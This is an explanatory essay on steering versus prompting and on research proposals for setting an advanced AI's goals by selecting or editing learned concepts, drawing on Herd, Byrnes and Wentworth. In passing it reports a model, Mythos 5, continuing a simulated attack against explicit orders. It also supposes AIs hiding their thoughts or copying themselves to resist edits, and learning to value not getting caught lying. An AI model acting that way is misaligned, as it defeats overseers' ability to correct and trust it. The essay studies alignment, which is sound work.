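Steering gives finer control than prompting over how strongly a behaviour changes. Within a moderate range, each equal increase in steering strength shifts the log-odds of the behaviour by about the same amount. With prompting, nobody knows in advance how much difference adding "very" to an instruction will make. Adding examples to the prompt gives rough control, though each new example has less effect than the one before.

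Prompting and steering probably differ most in what the model can do with the information. If the context contains "the baby is asleep until three", the robot's model can put off other noisy jobs for the same reason and return to the nursery after three. A steering vector for caution contains neither the reason nor the time, and the model may not detect it.

This also makes a sentence in the prompt easier to bypass than a steering vector. A visitor can dispute a sentence but not a vector, and Mythos 5 continued its attack despite having the relevant facts in its context. However, later layers sometimes undo part of a vector's effect.

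Developers can combine the two methods. Adding steering to a prompt helped models follow instructions about format. The robot's maker could state the room and the hours in the prompt, since these would be hard to represent with a single direction, and use a steering vector to make all of the robot's plans a little more cautious.

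## Proposals to set an advanced AI's goals from concepts it has learned

A prompt can tell the vacuuming robot to stay out of the nursery, and a steering vector can make its plans more cautious, but neither makes the baby's sleep one of the robot's own goals. Some researchers want to choose the goal itself, mostly for future systems that could pursue it in ways nobody had listed in advance. That ability makes a mistake in the goal much more serious than giving the robot the wrong nap time. Few of these ideas can be tested yet, so the case for and against them rests mostly on argument.

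### Selecting a goal instead of rewarding one

In January 2024, Seth Herd grouped several such ideas under the name *goals selected from learned knowledge*. Developers would first let a system learn about the world by any method that works. If it learns from enough human language, it will form representations of things like kindness, honesty and following an order. The developers would then find the representation they want and make it the system's goal.

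With reinforcement learning, developers instead have to build up the goal by rewarding examples of it. Herd compares this to teaching an alien what "kindness" means without a shared language. You could show it many scenes of people helping each other, but it might conclude that you meant something closer to charity. If you could read its mind, you could wait until it thought of kindness and signal "that!", or if it knew some of your language, you could use the word.

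Herd expects the learned concepts to be good because prediction provides more information than reward. A system that predicts the next frame of a video can compare its guess with the whole frame, whereas a reward is a single number. When a reader asked for evidence that prediction produces richer representations, Herd knew of no rigorous comparison and pointed to the success of language models, which are trained mostly by prediction.

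The main attraction of selection is that it should avoid the *inner alignment problem*, in which a system learns a different goal from the one its training was meant to teach, as when the mouse headed for the top-right corner instead of the cheese. Developers would set the goal directly rather than rely on rewards to produce the right one.

Developers can still choose the wrong concept, or one that stops making sense in unfamiliar situations. Herd thinks the modest goal of letting a particular team shut the system down for adjustments would reduce this risk. In Herd's view, language models already understand that goal well enough, but can't be trusted to understand "human flourishing" in every context. The goal would also let people correct other mistakes.

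Herd excludes constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles. The principles use concepts the model already has, and one phase fine-tunes the model on answers it has revised to fit the principles. But Herd objects to the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model rates answers against the principles and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The trained model could therefore learn some other goal that also earns high ratings.

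One reader suggested that reinforcement learning on an already trained model may also work mostly by selecting from what the model knows, which would make the distinction less sharp. Herd agreed, and wondered whether "explicit goal selection" would have been a better name. On this view, both methods select a goal, but when training uses rewards, nobody specifies which goal.

### Editing what an agent values

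Steven Byrnes studies the safety of a hypothetical AI that would learn roughly as the human brain does, and in 2023 he proposed a plan for setting such a system's goals. The system would have a *world model*, which represents how things are and what might happen, and a separate value function, which scores each thought the system has, including each possible plan. The system would tend to carry out plans with high scores. Programmers would write the value function as its own component, so they would know where to edit the system's goals, which they would not know with an ordinary policy network.

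Byrnes illustrates the edit with someone who comes to love the moon after the person they admire most tells them it is wonderful, which affects them deeply. They might start gazing at it, collecting moon-themed trading cards and applying to become an astronaut. These activities all become more attractive because they involve the moon, without anyone teaching them one by one.

In Byrnes's simplified model, a thought's value is a weighted average of the values of its parts:

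V(thought) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_nv_n

Here v_i is the value of part i, and w_i is how prominent that part is in the thought. Suppose a poster has a value of 2, a favourite band 4, hard training −3 and the moon 0. The edit raises the moon's value to 10 and leaves the other values unchanged.

| Thought | Weights of its parts | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang up a poster of the band | 0.5 band, 0.5 poster | 3.0 | 3.0 |
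| Hang up a poster of the moon | 0.5 moon, 0.5 poster | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Train for a trip to the moon | 0.4 moon, 0.6 hard training | −1.8 | 2.2 |

Changing one number reverses the person's choice of poster and makes the training worthwhile. It should also make the person want to protect the moon. Byrnes thinks it would be unpleasant to imagine a villain blowing up the moon, because the person would picture the moon and then its absence, and the value would drop.

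Byrnes's example for the AI is "human flourishing". Engineers would find the activations that represent this concept and edit the value function by hand to give them a very high value, without using reward or a training run. Because the edit changes weights, it is strictly speaking weight editing rather than injection.

Byrnes at first suggested setting every other value to zero, then considered whether this would make the AI incompetent. It might never recharge its battery, because recharging would have no value of its own. A perfect planner would still recharge, because the thought "recharge, and so be able to help people flourish later" contains the valued concept. A real system probably couldn't work out every useful habit from first principles each time. Byrnes therefore suggests letting the old values fade gradually while the system learns new ones for whatever serves the main goal.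 The system might then come to value some of these habits for their own sake and pursue them at the expense of flourishing. Byrnes hopes it would value them less than the goal they serve.

Another worry is that the AI might satisfy its goal by deceiving itself. Byrnes thinks it wouldn't, because it would judge a plan to deceive itself by its current values. Someone who loves the moon would not trick themselves into believing that a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon. A reader replied that people constantly do things like this. Some bodybuilders inject oil into their arms to look muscular, and people who value harmony often avoid the arguments that would resolve a conflict. The paper circle would satisfy someone whose concept of the moon is only a white circle overhead.

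Byrnes answered that these examples mix up different failures. Someone who wants enormous arms gets what they want from the oil, even if others think the wish is unwise. People who avoid arguments may be giving in to a short-term desire that conflicts with a long-term one. But the reader's point about shallow concepts still matters for the plan, because the AI will protect whatever the engineers selected, even if they meant to select something else.

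### Finding the right concept

Engineers could look for an AI's concept of "human flourishing" by playing videos to the AI and recording which activations appear when someone says the words. But those activations might represent a person saying "human flourishing", or a person saying it in a video, and an AI that valued either might fill the world with recordings. Byrnes accepts that this could happen and would have engineers check the candidate activations by studying when they appear and what they connect to.

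These checks would need to be thorough because the *AxBench* results showed that a direction that detects a concept well may be poor at producing it. An engineer could therefore find activations that reliably accompany the concept of flourishing and still assign a high value to the wrong thing.

Goals about the AI's own conduct are even harder to set. Suppose the engineers want it to value "I am being helpful". A video of Alice helping Bob shows a different concept from the AI itself helping someone. To find the right activations, the engineers would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, but its behaviour looks the same when it is only pretending. Byrnes calls this the *first-person problem*.

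A reader suggested showing the AI labelled videos of itself so that it would learn to recognise its own honest actions, much as people learn how their friends see them. This might teach the AI which actions are its own, but people can still label only what they notice. If they label the AI's statements as honest or dishonest, "dishonest" will mean "people caught it being dishonest", and the AI may learn to value not getting caught. Byrnes later wrote a long series of essays partly to solve the first-person problem, and ended with a vague idea and little hope that it would work.

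This is one reason Byrnes chose flourishing instead of helpfulness as the example. Byrnes also rejected more carefully defined goals, such as increasing the total well-being of all conscious beings in proportion to how conscious they are. That goal may be philosophically better, but it combines many concepts, and the edit needs something the AI represents as a single concept.

The engineers also have to make the edit after the AI has learned what flourishing is but before it is able and willing to resist, for example by hiding its thoughts or copying itself elsewhere. Byrnes hopes there will be a gap between these two points. Herd thinks a gap is likely because deep networks have so far improved fairly predictably. He adds that developers could probably make several attempts on a confined system that is less capable than a person.

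### Redirecting a search

John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes a similar edit to a system whose programmers did not build in a separate value function. Wentworth assumes that training may produce an internal search process, which takes a goal, considers possible plans and returns one that should achieve it. If the process works for many goals, as a navigation app works for many destinations, engineers could give it a new one. They would

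1. find the AI's internal concept for the goal they want, such as what the user intends;
2. find the search process;
3. rewire the process, or set its input, so that it searches for ways to achieve that concept.

Setting the input would be an edit to activations and so would count as injection, while rewiring would change the weights.

The plan assumes that the AI contains a search process that engineers can redirect. It also assumes the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which roughly holds that different learners, including people and AIs, will arrive at many of the same concepts because of how the world is organised. Elsewhere, Wentworth gives the example of "daytime". If it is bright outside your house, it is probably bright outside your office too. The same information is available in many places, so forming the concept helps a learner predict conditions in any of them.

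Wentworth argues that, if the assumptions hold, the edit removes the inner alignment problem completely, because engineers set the goal themselves. They must still choose a good goal, and they may have to compose it from the AI's internal concepts instead of finding it ready-made. Wentworth guesses that "what the user intends" will be easier to express in those concepts than "human values". Engineers would probably also have to repeat the edit during training, starting when the search process is only partly formed, so that a badly directed AI doesn't emerge before they intervene. Even so, Wentworth considers the plan too fragile for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

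Wentworth adds that if either assumption fails, many rival safety plans would also have serious problems, and the AI might not be very dangerous. The second point is reassuring only if dangerous AI needs this kind of search process, and critics of the plan doubt that it does.

In the comments on Wentworth's post, the researcher Rohin Shah called the plan an interesting baseline but preferred more complicated schemes, partly because they still work when the tools for reading a network are weak. In a *debate*, for example, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Even if the tools show only which neurons are active, one AI could point out that the other seems to be thinking about making pathogens. Such partial evidence doesn't help with redirecting a search, because engineers who know only roughly where the search process is, or roughly which concept it uses, can't safely rewire it.

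Current results fall far short of this. The maze and Sokoban agents were tiny networks, and editing them did not clearly give either one a new goal, so the results don't show whether a much more capable system would contain a search that engineers could redirect.

### Shortcuts built for the old goal

Shah also objected that capable AIs probably won't contain a search process that can easily switch goals. Checking every possible plan takes far too long, so an efficient system relies on *heuristics*, shortcuts for finding options that look promising. If training built those shortcuts for one goal, they may pick out the wrong options for another.

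A standard search method called A\* shows the problem. It scores each position n as

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the number of steps taken so far and h is a heuristic estimate of the steps still needed. The method explores positions with low scores first. Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and its old goal is four squares to the east, at (4, 0). An engineer changes the goal to (0, 3), three squares to the north, but leaves the old estimates in place.

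| First step | Score with old estimates | Score with new estimates |
|---|---|---|
| East, to (1, 0) | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| North, to (0, 1) | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

With the old estimates, the search first explores east, away from its new goal. It would still reach the goal eventually on a small grid, but it might never finish in a problem with billions of options.

Wentworth replied that a system can generate new heuristics when its goal changes. One way is to drop some of the problem's constraints and solve the easier version. In a maze, it can ignore the walls and measure the distance to the goal, which gives the new estimates in the table. This works for any destination. Other heuristics, such as "money and information are useful", depend much more on the environment than on the goal.

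Shah then asked what the search process would look like inside the AI. If the whole AI were one search with one permanent goal, training would have favoured filling it with heuristics for that goal. If the search were a tool that the rest of the AI used for a series of small tasks, redirecting it would not control whatever was choosing the tasks. Wentworth had the second design in mind. A planner often breaks a problem into smaller ones and calls the same search on each, so Wentworth proposed redirecting only the outermost call, which starts the others. Shah found this design plausible and saw no especially strong reason for redirection to fail, but still expected real systems to be more specialised.

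They also disagreed about whether the method would work on a person, given good enough tools for reading and editing a brain. Shah expected that it wouldn't. Wentworth expected that it would, and pointed to a colleague whose work over a couple of years had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and setting rules for an online forum. Wentworth argued that someone who can do all this must have a fairly general ability to pursue whatever goal comes up. But Wentworth also thought that most people act mainly from habit, so a person whose search had one fixed goal would behave very differently from an ordinary human.

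Mark Xu, another researcher in the discussion, argued that redirected systems would be at a disadvantage even if the redirection worked. For example, Stockfish, a leading chess program, combines search with a lot of specialised knowledge about winning. If you told it to get as many pawns as possible instead, much of that knowledge, including its stored endgame solutions, would be useless. Xu compared the loss in efficiency to using an older machine-learning method when competitors have the modern one. Another participant accepted that redirected AIs would be less efficient but thought they could still do well enough, as long as developers redirected all the powerful ones.

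Xu's argument also applies to the systems the redirected AI would build. People are much better at building systems that raise a measurable score than systems that serve human values, and an AI with the right goal might have the same difficulty. It could easily build a specialised tool to run a chip factory but might not know how to build one that reliably helps people, in which case it would face much the same alignment problem its makers had.

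### A goal in words

In Herd's third example, a developer builds an agent around a language model and writes the goal in its prompt, which requires no access to the network's internals. The software around the model keeps lists of plans and subgoals and periodically puts the current ones back into the context. A separate copy of the model can review the plan for conflicts with the goal before the agent acts. Because the goal is text, people can read it, correct it and explain the reasons for it. They can also read much of the agent's reasoning.

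Herd preferred this plan to the other two for language-model agents. It requires little beyond what developers already do, because they use prompts, task lists and reviews to make agents more useful. By 2026 coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were keeping such lists, and Herd described their automatic modes, which check some actions before carrying them out, as a minimal version of the review.

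The plan's weakness is that a model acts on a written goal only because earlier training taught it to follow instructions. Leading language models also go through reinforcement learning, and Herd acknowledges that combining a goal in words with such training brings back the problems selection was meant to avoid. The model may have picked up other goals from its rewards, which compete with the one in the prompt. Mythos 5, for example, sometimes continued its simulated attack despite an explicit order not to. A reviewer that is a copy of the same model may share its faults.

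One reader compared Herd's approach to raising children, which people have done with words for thousands of years, but thought something was missing. A child who learns that hitting is wrong cares about this only because they are attached to the parent who said so. Herd replied that telling a child only suggests a goal, whereas the proposed edit to a brain-like system would set how much the system cares about it. This is a good defence of Byrnes's plan, but giving a model a goal in words is much closer to what the parent does. The prompt supplies the content of the goal, and the model's willingness to pursue it has to come from somewhere else.

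In 2026, Herd thought it 50 to 90% likely that the first AI capable of taking control from people would be a language model with better memory, planning and awareness of its own mistakes. Herd thought developers would probably align it much as they do now, through training, with some additions. Herd expected the additions to include prompting, despite admitting that it sounds "laughably weak" as a solution, and the reviews, which a very intelligent model could probably get round.

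Herd had also become less sure which goal to set. An AI that follows instructions is probably easier to build than one with good values of its own, and people can ask it about the risks of an instruction before they give it. But it also gives whoever controls it increasingly dangerous abilities. This worry had moved Herd partly back towards favouring AI with good values, which would not depend on the person giving the orders.

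### Concepts that change as the AI learns

Any of the three plans can start well and go wrong later, because a capable AI keeps learning and its concepts change. Suppose that when engineers make an edit like Byrnes's, the network represents "people are flourishing" with the pair of activations (1, 0) and "people say they are happy" with (0.6, 0.8). The engineers set the value function to multiply the first number by 10 and the second by 0, so flourishing scores 10 and claims to be happy score 6. As the network learns more, it reorganises its concepts, and the two patterns change places. If the value function stays the same, claims to be happy now score 10 and flourishing scores 6.

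A concept can also fail even if its activations don't change. Byrnes describes a concept as a bundle of associations that usually go together. In an unfamiliar situation, a plan may fit some of them very well and conflict with others. For example, talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith might count as helping in some ways and as doing harm in others. New technology would create many stranger cases, and an AI looking for the best match to its concept might seek them out. Such cases also exist in the nursery, where a sedated baby fits the concept "asleep and undisturbed" extremely well.

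Another critic of redirecting a search compares the AI to an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls before deciding whether to eat meat. The altruist's real concern is probably closer to whether animals can suffer, but the soul is the best concept available at the time. An AI with a similarly crude concept might behave well for a while. As it learned finer distinctions, its goal could develop in several directions, and the engineers would not have chosen which. The critic suggests adjusting the goal throughout training, so that the relevant concepts improve along with the AI's abilities. But this training would need a good specification of the goal, which brings back part of the problem that selecting a learned concept was meant to solve.

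Byrnes thinks people underestimate this difficulty because of how they use words like "flourishing". When people ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they imagine it from several angles and notice whether it seems good to them. The word seems to apply sensibly to almost anything because they draw on their whole moral sense each time. An AI with an edited value function would only check how closely the future resembled a concept it had learned.

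Some readers thought this was unfair to current models, which already make sensible moral judgments about odd situations. One guessed that, after a day's reflection, Byrnes's views would be closer to Claude Opus 4's than to most people's. Byrnes thinks such situations are less novel than they look, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. Byrnes also thinks today's language models behave well mainly because they imitate human writing, and expects later kinds of AI to depend much less on imitation. If that forecast is wrong, the objection to selecting goals is weaker than Byrnes believes.

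The AI could avoid any plan for which its concepts might fail. This would be fairly safe, but the AI might do nothing, and developers would then be tempted to reduce its caution until it became useful. It could instead ask people for guidance. That works if software separate from its motivation detects the difficult cases and someone can understand them quickly enough to answer. If the AI decides when to ask, "asking when in doubt" is one more concept that may fail in an unfamiliar situation, such as when the person answering is confused or the AI has phrased the question to get a particular answer.

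### Byrnes's reassessment

In 2023 Byrnes was unsure whether editing the value function would lead to a good future, but called it the least bad plan available. In December 2025 Byrnes's *My AGI safety research* compared it with the main alternative, designing a better reward function based on the instincts that lead people to care about each other. Byrnes concluded that both plans have severe problems, which may or may not be solvable.

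The main concern about the edit was that it conflicted with continued learning and changing concepts. Byrnes was also uneasy about creating something with motives unlike those of any person or animal, since there would be no experience to go by. The rival plan has a precedent in humans, whose instincts sometimes produce kind and sensible adults. But those instincts may work only in someone who, unlike a superintelligence, thinks at human speed and lives among others of similar power.

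By then Byrnes had come to see the two plans as points on a scale of how much rewards continue to shape what the AI wants. If rewards keep shaping it, the AI gets steadily better at exploiting mistakes in the reward, but if they stop, its values stay attached to concepts that may no longer mean the same thing. An edit followed by a freeze is close to the second extreme.

Byrnes went further in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), expressing much more pessimism about editing an AI's desires than about the reward-based plan. Byrnes still had ideas for installing some goals, but only those that are fairly simple, concrete, easy to check against immediate results or related to people's feelings. These ideas did not extend to a goal such as "what people would want if they knew more". This limit undermines much of the original appeal of selection, which was that an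 AI could take on a complicated goal because it had already learned what the words meant.

The same notes also return to the choice between locking in an AI's values and letting them develop. Locked-in values leave no room for moral progress and may fail when the world changes, but if values can develop, nobody can know what the AI will want later. Byrnes had found both options unacceptable and repeatedly failed to settle on one. The notes lean towards letting values develop, since human societies already live with that risk, and towards trusting the AI to protect the values it considers important.

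Byrnes had come to prefer building an AI that cares about finding the truth and telling people, even when they don't want to hear it. It would study how to protect the world from dangerous AI and discuss the options with people, who would make the decisions. Its motives would come from a reward function modelled on human social instincts, so this is a version of the rival plan. Byrnes expected this plan to fail too, but thought the alternatives were worse.
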